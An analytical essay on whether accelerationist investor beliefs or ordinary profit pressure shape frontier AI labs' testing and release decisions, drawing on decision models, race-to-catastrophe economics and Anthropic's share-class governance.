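# Investor ideology or return pressure: what drives release and safety decisions at frontier AI labs

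## What has to be separated: investor belief, return pressure and founder control

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Training is so expensive that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have raised vast sums from outside investors, and some AI investors have strong public opinions about how fast the technology should develop. Accelerationism is the belief that faster AI development is good in itself or saves lives, and that safety restraints mostly do harm. An accelerationist investor is one whose partners have publicly stated that belief, whatever they do in private. Such investors might well push labs to cut safety investment, meaning the staff, computing power, money and time a lab devotes to reducing harm from its models. They might also try to influence release decisions, which cover whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards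 a lab makes a model available. But any investor with money at stake has some reason to push the same way, which makes the effect of belief hard to separate from that of return pressure.

In an invented case, a fund whose partners have published accelerationist essays buys shares in a lab. A year later the lab releases a new model nine days after it is ready for safety tests. This interval, the testing window, was six weeks for the previous model. What caused the lab to shorten the window?

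An outsider who knows only that testing lasted nine days can't tell why it was so short. The fund's partners may have pressed for a short test because they think delay kills people. They may have pressed for it because the lab needed revenue before its next sale of shares, in which case partners with no opinions about AI would have done the same. The founders may have wanted short tests all along and picked this fund because its partners agreed with them. Or the lab may have hurried because a rival was about to release something similar, without any pressure from the fund.

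### How the money works

A venture fund is a pool of money that a firm's partners raise from outside backers, such as pension funds and university endowments, and invest in young companies in exchange for shares. The partners commonly take a yearly fee of around 2% of the pool and around 20% of any profit. A fund usually runs for about ten years, and its shares bring in little or no cash until the fund sells them, so the partners need the companies to rise in value and a way to sell the shares.

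Return pressure is the push from any profit-seeking investor for a company to earn revenue and raise its value. According to *The mind of Mark Andreesen*, an older profile of Marc Andreessen, three thousand startups a year came with an introduction to Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture firm he co-founded, and it invested in fifteen. At least ten of those would fold, three or four would prosper, and one might be worth more than a billion dollars. About once a decade, with great luck, a company would return a thousand times the investment. Because a fund can lose no more than it invested but has no limit on what it can gain, Andreessen argues in The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen on Evaluating Founders and AI's Consumer Surplus* (2026) that missing a Google is a far worse mistake than losing $10 million on a startup that fails. Partners with that payoff will tolerate a lot of risk in a company,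 even without a theory about AI.

In a funding round, a company sells new shares to investors at an agreed price, and that price multiplied by the company's total number of shares is its valuation. An initial public offering (IPO) is the first sale of shares to the general public, after which anyone can trade them and early investors can cash out. In *AI泡沫破了吗？*, 鲍 covers an October 2026 podcast on which investors discussed Anthropic's planned IPO at a valuation of about $2 trillion. One of them, Chamath Palihapitiya, advised the company to accept $1 trillion and raise $200–250 billion at once to secure its computing power. If those valuations include the new money, raising $250 billion means selling a quarter of the company at $1 trillion but only an eighth at $2 trillion. A higher valuation therefore lets founders raise the same sum while giving up less of the company. An impressive model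 released shortly before a round could help the founders as much as existing investors.

Investors' ability to push through a release they want depends on their control rights, which are legal powers to elect directors, veto decisions or replace managers. An investor can have a large share of the profits but very little control. Founder control means that founders hold enough votes or board power to overrule other shareholders. Some labs are also public benefit corporations, which the law requires to balance shareholders' profit against a stated public purpose. This gives directors a lawful reason to turn down money.

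### What accelerationist investors believe

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is the best-known statement of the creed. It defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", which Andreessen wants so that an upward spiral of markets and invention can continue forever. The manifesto and Andreessen's other writing repeatedly make three claims that a believer could hold separately.

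Andreessen makes three claims in favor of developing AI quickly. The first is that the risk is low. In a June 2023 essay quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that AI has no wants or goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. The second is that delay will cause deaths. The Manifesto states, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been blocked, "a form of murder". The third is that speed is good in itself. Andreessen calls advancing technology one of the most virtuous things people can do, and names stagnation and deceleration among the movement's enemies.

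Each of these claims would lead an investor to ask for something different. Someone who only thinks the risk is low should change their mind when a test finds something alarming. An investor who worries about the harm done by delay might accept that the danger is real and still ask for release, because more people would die waiting, but should support a two-day test that removes a large risk. For someone who values speed for its own sake, no result could justify the delay, even if the test is quick and informative. Andreessen mixes all three claims, so it is hard to guess what a partner with these views would say about nine days of testing compared with six weeks.

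Most of the Manifesto's targets are matters of public policy, such as central planning and the precautionary principle (the rule that a technology should be held back until it is shown to be safe). But the ideas it opposes also include "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management", and technology companies have departments named after the last two. A founder who read the list before a board meeting could reasonably take it as a view on the lab's own safety budget.

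The Manifesto also contains the clearest point at which belief and profit separate. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that creators of a technology capture about 2% of its value, while the other 98% goes to society. In the 2026 conversation about founders, Andreessen put the public's share of AI's value at about 99%. A fund's partners earn their living from the small remainder. An investor who seeks only profit should therefore be indifferent to a month's delay that costs the lab no revenue, whereas a sincere accelerationist should object to it on behalf of everyone else. A discriminating case is a decision like this one, in which the two investors would want different things. In most decisions, early release also brings in money, so both want the same thing.

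Andreessen's later statements are still optimistic, but their emphasis shifts. On New Year's Day the firm re-aired a discussion of the essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2026). In May Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI's long-term impact would be overwhelmingly positive, according to the summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026). A month later, in *Beyond P(doom)*, Andreessen and Girishankar (2026) discussed regulation, policy choices and infrastructure as the main barriers to progress. In *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (a16z, 2026), Andreessen held that utopians and doomers are both too optimistic about the pace of change, because eight billion people are messy. That opinion is hard to reconcile with the talk of murder. If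 the world takes up AI slowly whatever the labs do, a few extra weeks of testing should lead to fewer deaths than the Manifesto implies.

### Four explanations of a lab's behaviour

Andreessen's Manifesto supports the view that **investor belief** matters, since it treats ideas as causes. He argues that the precautionary principle stopped the spread of nuclear power and that six decades of demoralization held technology back. If cautious ideas can have that effect, accelerationist ideas in a boardroom could presumably speed up a model's release. Among critics, Johnston (2026), of the watchdog group The Midas Project, comes closest to this explanation. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* surveys 18 of the firm's investments and connects a tolerance for reckless products with the partners' campaign against AI rules. But its evidence concerns policy and mostly consumer products, and applies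 to a frontier lab's release decisions only by analogy.

The **need for capital** would push labs to hurry whatever their investors believed. 张, in *三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO*, reports a version of this argument from the CNBC journalist Deirdre Bosa. In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow frontier development. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, backed the call and said that OpenAI would not go public that year because listing would be unwise given the safety situation. Bosa found this unsurprising, since public markets bring growth targets, quarterly reports and a share price that moves every second, and the labs' private valuations already assume rapid progress. Some market observers in the same article suspected that the slowdown itself had financial motives, because "we are slowing down for safety" is easier to tell investors than "we cannot afford this".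 Return pressure can evidently favour delay as well as haste. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, thought it unclear how the pledges would affect the labs' planned offerings.

A third possibility is that labs act on what their **founders** already believed. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that those beliefs are real. Alexander points out that lab leaders who warn of catastrophe gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. Researchers without a corporate stake worry too. In a survey of 1,580 conference authors, mostly academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. This is good evidence against the theory that the warnings are marketing, but it doesn't show that the beliefs govern release dates. Founders do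 at least contradict investors in public. Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*, reported Amodei's attack on Andreessen's case that governments should leave AI alone because it is "just math".

**Competition between labs** is another possible driver. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that over 1,100 lab employees, including Amodei and several co-founders, asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to pace AI development. The request makes most sense if the signatories think a lab that slows down alone will just fall behind. Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the labs could stop themselves. The disagreement is about how much freedom a single lab has. If rivals set a lab's pace, there is little left for its founders or investors to decide.

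The explanations overlap. Competition, for example, adds to the need for capital, because a lab that falls behind will find its next round harder to raise. But the explanations differ on what would happen if the accelerationist investors were replaced by others who brought the same money and had no special views about AI. The lab would test for longer if investor belief was the cause, and would still test for nine days if the cause was capital, founders or rivals.

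### The effect to look for

That thought experiment defines the effect of belief as the difference between what a lab did and what the same lab would have done at the same time, with the same money, from investors who did not hold the belief. If *T*(accelerationist) is the lab's testing window under its actual investors and *T*(neutral) is its window under the replacements, the effect is *T*(neutral) − *T*(accelerationist). Nobody can observe both numbers for one lab. People can only compare two different labs, which mixes the effect of belief with the effects of other differences between them.

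Suppose, for example, that cars with thrill-seeking passengers go faster than other cars. The passengers may be urging the driver on, in which case the same driver would slow down with calmer company. This is an influence effect. Or drivers who like speed may have friends who like speed, in which case this driver would go just as fast alone. This is a selection effect. Or everyone could be late for a motor race, which would explain both why these passengers are in the car and why the driver is hurrying. The race would then be a confounder, a third factor that affects two things and can make one appear to cause the other.

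An influence effect is a change in a lab's behaviour that an investor causes after investing. A selection effect arises because like-minded investors and founders choose each other. Founders often have several offers, and a founder who dislikes long safety tests has good reason to take money from an investor who dislikes them too. A boom is a plausible confounder because it attracts investors who are willing to take risks and also brings rivals' releases closer together. Founder control makes influence less likely and selection more likely, because the founder makes the lab's decisions and chose its investors.

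In a hypothetical case, a lab with accelerationist investors tests for nine days and a lab with neutral investors tests for 30, a gap of 21 days. If the first lab would have tested for 12 days with neutral investors, investor belief accounts for three days of the gap, and selection and confounders account for the other 18. Attributing the whole gap to investor belief would overstate its effect sevenfold.

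"The same money" also has to mean the same sum, at the same date and price, with the same control rights. Believers may invest when nobody else will. Twenty-one of 22 venture firms turned Anthropic down in its early days, according to 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026). Without a willing investor, a lab in that position might be smaller or not exist at all. Keeping a lab in business is a real and possibly very large effect, but it comes from supplying capital and doesn't show whether the investor later argues for shorter tests.

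### Deciding who counts as an accelerationist

All of this assumes that someone can sort investors into believers and others. The obvious way is to read what they publish, but they own AI companies, so their writing may reflect their financial interests. Strom-Olsen (2026), in *The Self-Interested Case for Techno-Optimism*, notes that the Manifesto's route to salvation coincides neatly with corporate self-enrichment. Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz explained their support for Donald Trump in 2024 partly by the needs of startups; Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) argues that they wanted access and power. Johnston reports that their firm is spending tens of millions of dollars on AI policy and helped to launch a $100 million political fund.

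These critics establish a motive, but they don't show insincerity. A person who truly thought that AI would save millions of lives would probably buy shares in it. Alexander's argument about lab leaders suggests a better test, which is whether someone expressed the belief before acquiring the financial stake. This works well for founders with a long written record, but badly for Andreessen, who co-founded the firm in 2009 and had been investing in technology for about fourteen years by the time of the Manifesto.

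Partners in the same firm can also hold different views. When 404 Media quoted the Manifesto, it inserted "a16z" in brackets after Andreessen's "We", but the notice at the foot of the essay's own page says that such posts are the views of the individuals who wrote them, not of the firm. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) is a better source for the firm's position because it carries both founders' names and the firm's. But it is about bad government policy, which it presents as the main threat to startups. Plenty of people oppose regulation and still want a lab to test its models properly, so the agenda is weak evidence of accelerationism in the sense that matters here.

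The meaning of "accelerationist" also varies. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up its argument as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". An investor who agreed might call themselves an accelerationist and still ask for the six-week delay.

Anjney Midha's case is a useful test of any rule for coding investors. He was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), where he led frontier AI investments, and he sits on the board of the French lab Mistral. He was also an early backer of Anthropic with his own money, and a16z's *Anjney Midha* lists the lab among his angel investments. Coding him by employer would give Anthropic an accelerationist investor because of an essay he didn't write, while coding by the firm's capital would omit his stake. Coding him by his own statements would give a third result. TBPN Digest's *Anjney Midha on why he backed Mistral's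 $200M Series A* (2025) records his opinion that the best AI teams ship a model only once it clears set capability thresholds, rather than following the software habit of shipping early. That remark is more about product quality than safety, but it doesn't favor rushing releases. Midha has since left a16z to found AMP, which Roof's *Andreessen Horowitz General Partner Midha to Establish Compute Firm* describes as a venture to supply computing power and capital to frontier AI teams, so a coding rule also has to account for dates.

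The most defensible rule is probably to classify whoever put up the money, using statements made before the investment by the people who would exercise its control rights. Under that rule, Midha's early stake in Anthropic counts as accelerationist only if Midha had expressed such views by then, and AMP needs its own classification. The rule will leave many investors unclassified, because most have never published a manifesto. With only a handful of frontier labs to compare, reclassifying one investor like Midha could change the result, so anyone who reports a link between belief and behaviour should show that it holds under either classification.

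## Economic theory: when would an investor's beliefs change a lab's decision?

Replacing a lab's accelerationist investors with neutral ones would change its testing window only if the two groups wanted different windows. A worked example of one release decision, using invented numbers, shows when they would.

### One release decision

A lab has finished an AI model that will earn $2 billion a month once released. The lab can release it now or test it for another month. The extra month of testing would cut the chance of a serious incident by 1 percentage point. An incident would cost the lab $50 billion and everyone else $300 billion.

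An investor who cares only about profit compares a month's revenue of $2 billion with the expected loss that testing avoids. That loss is 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, so this investor wants to release. An investor who also counts harm to others puts the expected loss at 1% of $350 billion, or $3.5 billion, and wants to wait.

The accelerationist in this example thinks the extra month would cut the risk by only 0.1 points, and that getting the AI model to the public a month sooner is worth $1 billion on top of the lab's revenue. For this investor, waiting costs $3 billion and avoids an expected loss of $0.05 billion, or $0.35 billion if they count everyone's losses. Like the profit-seeker, they want to release the model, so an outsider who sees the release can't tell which of the two was behind it.

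Now suppose the AI model is a minor upgrade and would earn only $0.3 billion a month. The profit-seeker waits to avoid an expected loss of $0.5 billion. The accelerationist puts the cost of waiting at $1.3 billion and still wants to release.

| Investor | Gain from waiting ($bn) | Cost of waiting if revenue is $2bn | Choice | Cost of waiting if revenue is $0.3bn | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
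| Profit-seeker | 0.5 | 2 | Release | 0.3 | Wait |
| Counts harm to others | 3.5 | 2 | Wait | 0.3 | Wait |
| Accelerationist | 0.05 to 0.35 | 3 | Release | 1.3 | Release |

In general, an investor wants to wait when

*d* × (*L* + *w* × *H*) > *R* + *v*

Here *d* is the investor's estimate of how much waiting the month cuts the chance of an incident, *L* is the lab's loss from an incident, and *H* is everyone else's loss. The weight *w* runs from 0, for an investor who ignores harm to others, to 1, for one who counts it in full. *R* is the month's revenue, and *v* is the value the investor puts on speed beyond that revenue. A pure profit-seeker has *w* = 0 and *v* = 0. A decision is a discriminating case when the profit-seeker would wait but the accelerationist would not. With these numbers, that happens at any monthly revenue below $0.5 billion.

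Andreessen's three claims affect different parts of the formula. Believing that the risk is low means a small *d*, and valuing speed for its own sake means a large *v*. Someone who worries about deaths from delay also has a large *v*, but should count deaths from an incident too, which means *w* = 1. This can make a sincere accelerationist more cautious than an ordinary fund. If they accept the 1-point estimate and value a month at $1 billion, and revenue is $2 billion, waiting gains $3.5 billion and costs $3 billion, so they wait while the profit-seeker releases.

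An incident might also slow AI down, which is one way to make sense of Rao's accelerationist case for pacing. If a month of testing cuts the chance of an incident by 1 percentage point, it saves time on average only if an incident would set the field back by more than 100 months. If it cuts the chance by 10 points, the threshold falls to 10 months.

Profit-seeking alone can produce a lot of haste, because a lab doesn't bear all the harm it causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Making the lab pay would only partly fix this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses "judgment-proof" firms, whose assets are too small to cover what they could owe. Suppose a court would order the lab to pay the full $300 billion, but the company is worth $100 billion.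 It can't lose more than that, so testing saves it $1 billion in expectation. If delay costs $2 billion a month, a profit-seeking lab still releases.

Trout also lists overconfidence among the distortions to expect in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. An overconfident founder has a small *d* even without any ideology, so a low estimate of risk is weak evidence of accelerationism.

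### What rivals and customers add

The worked example has only one lab. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds losing.

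Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by *s* × *e*. But the trim also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions.

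Accelerationist investors could make this race either safer or more dangerous. An investor who wants AI soon for everyone's sake shouldn't much mind which lab builds it, so their enmity should be low, whereas a profit-seeker with all their money in one lab should mind a great deal. But a low estimate of risk makes the race much more dangerous. If two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both think that cutting precautions is a tenth as dangerous as it really is, the same reasoning leads them to take no precautions at all.

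Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know each other's capabilities. The leading team then always wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. For example, a team with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.2. So a lab in a close race has little room for testing, regardless of who owns it.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of labs' speed comes from rivalry. In Gan's model, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan borrows from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a single rule held all three labs to the pace that was best for them jointly, the transition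 would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

Gan calculates that when labs are moving at racing speed, each extra month of delay would lower their cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. A lab that is impatient for its payoff and counts only its own share of the hazard should still accept a month's delay if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.75 points. Gan attributes the haste that these two factors don't explain to the contest for commercial leadership.

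Gan's calculation shows that rivalry could explain the labs' speed with little role for investors' beliefs, but it can't rule out optimism about risk. Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes the labs put half their computing power into capability research, so anything else that makes real labs hurry would count as rivalry. If the labs thought the hazard was a tenth as large, they would expect a month's delay to save only 0.83 points, and they would race about as fast with almost no contest.

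Rivalry doesn't always lead to racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximizing firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than a firm's top speed of 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own progress and falls at rate *β* with its rival's.

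The outcome depends on the size of the hazard. If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race and can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it, and constant racing is not. Between those boundaries, both are equilibria. In one of the paper's illustrations, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Both firms would be better off pacing. But in an example where the leader slows down and its rival keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing.

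Profit alone can lead firms to restrain themselves, so a slow lab doesn't necessarily have altruistic owners. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be even easier if firms counted some of society's losses. An investor who thought the hazard was 0.09 instead of 0.9 would want to race even if the rival offered to pace.

A lab's decision also depends on what it believes about its rival. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that each suspect their competitor will never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. A lab whose investors publicly reject any slowdown might therefore lead its rival to race too. The investors' beliefs would then have sped up both labs, so a comparison of the two would show no difference.

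*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result: players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The difference depends on whether one lab's restraint makes anyone safer. If a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, a lab suffers the loss whether or not it waits, so the loss doesn't affect its decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's work, a leader that pauses gets at least a period of safety, and its rival may pause too.

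Business customers give labs another reason to be careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give travelers bad legal advice. The businesses bear the cost of these accidents, so they will pay more for a safer AI model. The provider therefore profits from safety even if accidents never hurt its reputation. But because it has to bargain over fees, it keeps only part of the benefit, so it may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole.

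Suppose the extra month in the release example also saves customers $1 billion in accident losses, and the lab recovers half of that through higher fees. The profit-seeker's gain from waiting doubles to $1 billion, so they wait whenever monthly revenue is below that. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, which mostly threaten people who aren't the lab's customers. Any effect of investors' beliefs should be easier to find in work on catastrophic risks, because every profit-seeking lab has a reason to prevent errors that annoy its customers.

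### Real decisions that might separate belief from profit

Cases that distinguish ideology from profit-seeking are much harder to find in practice than in the example, because outsiders don't know how much a test would reduce the risk. If delay costs $0.3 billion a month, the profit-seeker waits only if the test cuts the chance of an incident by more than 0.6 percentage points. If the lab's own estimate was 0.5, it would release for profit alone. It would also release if a month's delay cost it another $1 billion because customers left for a rival. A case is convincing only if the same choice is clearly the profitable one across the whole range of plausible estimates.

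An investor's beliefs could most directly change a lab's decisions about delays that cost little revenue. Examples include delays for extra tests on minor upgrades, on free research releases and on AI models that only the lab's own staff will use. Delaying an internal model loses no sales, but it may slow the lab's research, and research speed is worth money when labs are racing each other.

Labs also have to decide where the computing power for safety research comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starts with a lab that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. An accelerationist should want any extra computing power for safety to come from customers, because taking it from capability research would delay new capabilities. A profit-seeker should want it to come from whichever source costs the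 lab less. Gan measures that cost by the services customers lose, and one frontier lab's accounts suggest that taking computing power from capability research costs less. A lab that protected its capability research anyway would fit the accelerationist pattern, but a profit-seeking lab might do the same to stay ahead of rivals.

A joint slowdown would remove that excuse. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition to the US government by lab employees, describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at Davos in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. In Gan's race, the slower common pace also maximizes the labs' joint payoff. So a profit-seeking investor who accepted those risk estimates should support a binding agreement, while one who valued speed for its own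 sake should oppose it.

An investor could still oppose a joint slowdown for other reasons, such as doubting the risk estimates or owning shares in the companies that supply chips and data centers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to it. Opposition would be most revealing if it came from an investor who agreed that the danger was real and owned shares in a lab but little else in AI.

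The two motives could also lead investors to different positions on regulation that protects established labs from new competitors (regulatory capture). A profit-seeking shareholder in an established lab should welcome such rules, and an accelerationist should object. But people disagree about which rules have this effect. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes Amodei telling critics that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that put frontier companies at a disadvantage. If that is right, the rules would cost Anthropic's shareholders money, and both kinds of investor would have a reason to oppose them.

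A venture fund's support for open models, which anyone can download and run, would reveal something about its beliefs only if most of its AI money was in a closed lab, because open models compete with what closed labs sell. Many accelerationists favor open models, and in Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), the a16z co-founder defends them as critical for security, innovation and competition. But a16z also describes open-source AI as "not just ideology, but business strategy". *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by the venture firm Foundation Capital, explains the strategy. A few frontier labs sell the model as their product, while for everyone else it is a cost or a building block, so a fund that owns dozens of software startups makes money when AI models are cheap.

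### How belief could reach a lab's decision

An investor who wants a different decision than the founders do still needs a way to get it. The simplest is to choose which labs to fund. Suppose one lab tests for nine days and another for 30, and an accelerationist fund invests $10 billion in the first. The first lab grows and supplies more of the world's AI, although neither lab has changed its testing. This could matter a great deal to the public, but a study of changes within each lab would not detect it.

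An investor with enough votes can change a lab's policy directly, but under founder control investors don't have enough votes, whatever they believe. A fund that owns 5% of the lab gets 5% of the revenue from an early release and bears 5% of the lab's loss from an incident, so the release is profitable for the fund whenever it is profitable for the lab. The value of speed to the public doesn't shrink with the stake. An investor who sincerely believes in that value therefore has relatively more reason to act on the belief when its stake is small, but less power to do so.

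An investor needs no legal rights to persuade founders. In the $0.3 billion case, an investor could change the decision of profit-seeking founders by convincing them that the test would cut the risk by less than 0.6 points. Founders who counted harm to others would be much harder to persuade, because they would wait unless they believed the figure was below about 0.09 points. If the founders already agreed with the investor, the match between the investor's beliefs and the lab's decision would be a selection effect.

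Investors can also threaten to withhold money from the next funding round. They could say so explicitly, or the founders could guess what would please the investors they need money from.

Political spending works differently because it changes the law for every lab at once. Suppose a law requires 30 days of testing, two labs comply, and a campaign paid for by accelerationist investors gets the law repealed. Both labs then cut their testing to nine days. Because the two labs test for equally long before and after the repeal, comparing them would suggest that investors had no effect, even though they removed 21 days of testing from each. Voluntary agreements can hide investors' influence in the same way. Gan describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but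 sets no limit on speed. If any investor helped keep a speed limit out, the effect would be the same at all the labs that signed.

The motives behind political spending are at least as mixed as those behind investment. Masnick (2026) highlights one of Andreessen and Horowitz's reasons for backing Trump that has little to do with the speed of AI: they complained that President Biden and the head of the US securities regulator would not meet them. Labs spend on politics too, so their founders partly shape the legal rules they face. Vox reports that Anthropic launched a political fund to support candidates who favor AI regulation, against an operation backed by OpenAI.

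### If one fund leaves, another pays

A standard objection to the idea that any single investor matters is that a lab can get the same money from another investor, whether an accelerationist fund threatens to leave or a cautious fund refuses to invest because the lab is reckless.

How far this holds depends on the next-best offer. Suppose the lab in the $0.3 billion case is raising $10 billion, and a fund offers to invest the full amount at a valuation of $200 billion, including the new money, in return for 5% of the shares. The fund threatens to withdraw unless the lab skips the extra month of testing. That testing is worth a net $0.2 billion to the lab (the $0.5 billion of avoided loss minus $0.3 billion of revenue). If another fund would invest at $199 billion, switching costs the existing shareholders about $0.05 billion, and the founders should refuse. If the next-best offer is $190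 billion, switching costs them about $0.5 billion, and founders who care only about money should give in.

When many investors compete for shares in a lab, no single fund has much leverage, because the next-best offer is close to the best one. When capital is scarce, the lab may have no second offer. Anthropic was in roughly that position when 21 of 22 venture firms turned it down. A lab that needs tens of billions of dollars can also run short of alternatives, because few investors can supply that much.

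Even when many investors are competing to fund a lab, the one who replaces a departing investor may hold the same beliefs. If both are accelerationists, the lab will behave as before, and an observer might wrongly conclude that belief had no effect. The departing partner may also go on advising the founders or funding political campaigns.

The objection is strongest when a lab is mature, has several funding offers, and has founders who hold most of the votes, and weakest when a lab is young and running out of cash. That is also when an investor can most easily demand a board seat or a veto, and the lab may still be bound by those rights long after it can raise money easily.

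## Governance documents: who has the power to decide a release

A lab's charter and its contracts with investors record what control it gave up to raise money. They help determine whether an outside investor could force the lab to release a model or stop it from releasing one, but they don't show what investors tell founders in private.

Forcing a lab to release a model takes different powers from blocking a decision. Investors in young companies often ask for vetoes over decisions such as selling the company or issuing new shares. A veto can stop a lab from acting, but it can't make the lab release a model that the investor thinks has spent too long in testing. To force a release, the investor would need enough votes on the board of directors to replace the chief executive. The investor could still use a veto to bargain, for instance by refusing to approve a share issue until the lab released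 the model.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, which separate voting rights from rights to profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
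| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company formed by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic has seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four, and shareholders elect the other three in the general vote. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the founders' single Class F share alone carries a majority of that vote. A fund that bought every Class A share would therefore elect no directors. This would stay true if Anthropic sold more stock, because new shares don't dilute Class F.

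Outsiders could gain a say if the founders disagreed. Any four of the seven can direct the Class F vote, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If no majority of them agrees, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Suppose three founders back a board candidate, three oppose the candidate and one abstains. If 70% of the Class A votes go to the candidate, so do 70% of the Class F votes, and the candidate wins.

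Class F also disappears if fewer than three of the founders remain in their holding company for 90 days. Even then, the general vote would fill only three of the seven board seats, because the trust's share does not expire. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board would then split into three groups with three-year terms, so outsiders could need several annual elections to win those three seats.

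Anthropic's founders have a much larger share of the vote than of the company. Lichtenberg reports that each holds about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so each founder owns about 1.4% and the seven together own about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with 2% of the profits and 50.1% of the vote. A small stake gives founders more room to act on their beliefs, whether those favor caution or speed, but 2% would still be worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL mentions.

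Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, Zinner reports, but their Class N shares carry no general vote. Google trains its own frontier models, so a voting stake would give a competitor a say in the company's affairs. If Google sold its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would generally turn into Class A shares, but the buyer would only join the 49.9%.

Investors had slightly more power before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October. Holders of preferred shares, the kind venture funds usually buy, had elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi. Older versions of the charter required certain decisions to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director the investors had elected. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, so five other directors could have approved a decision without her. A confidential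 agreement listed these decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether any concerned AI models.

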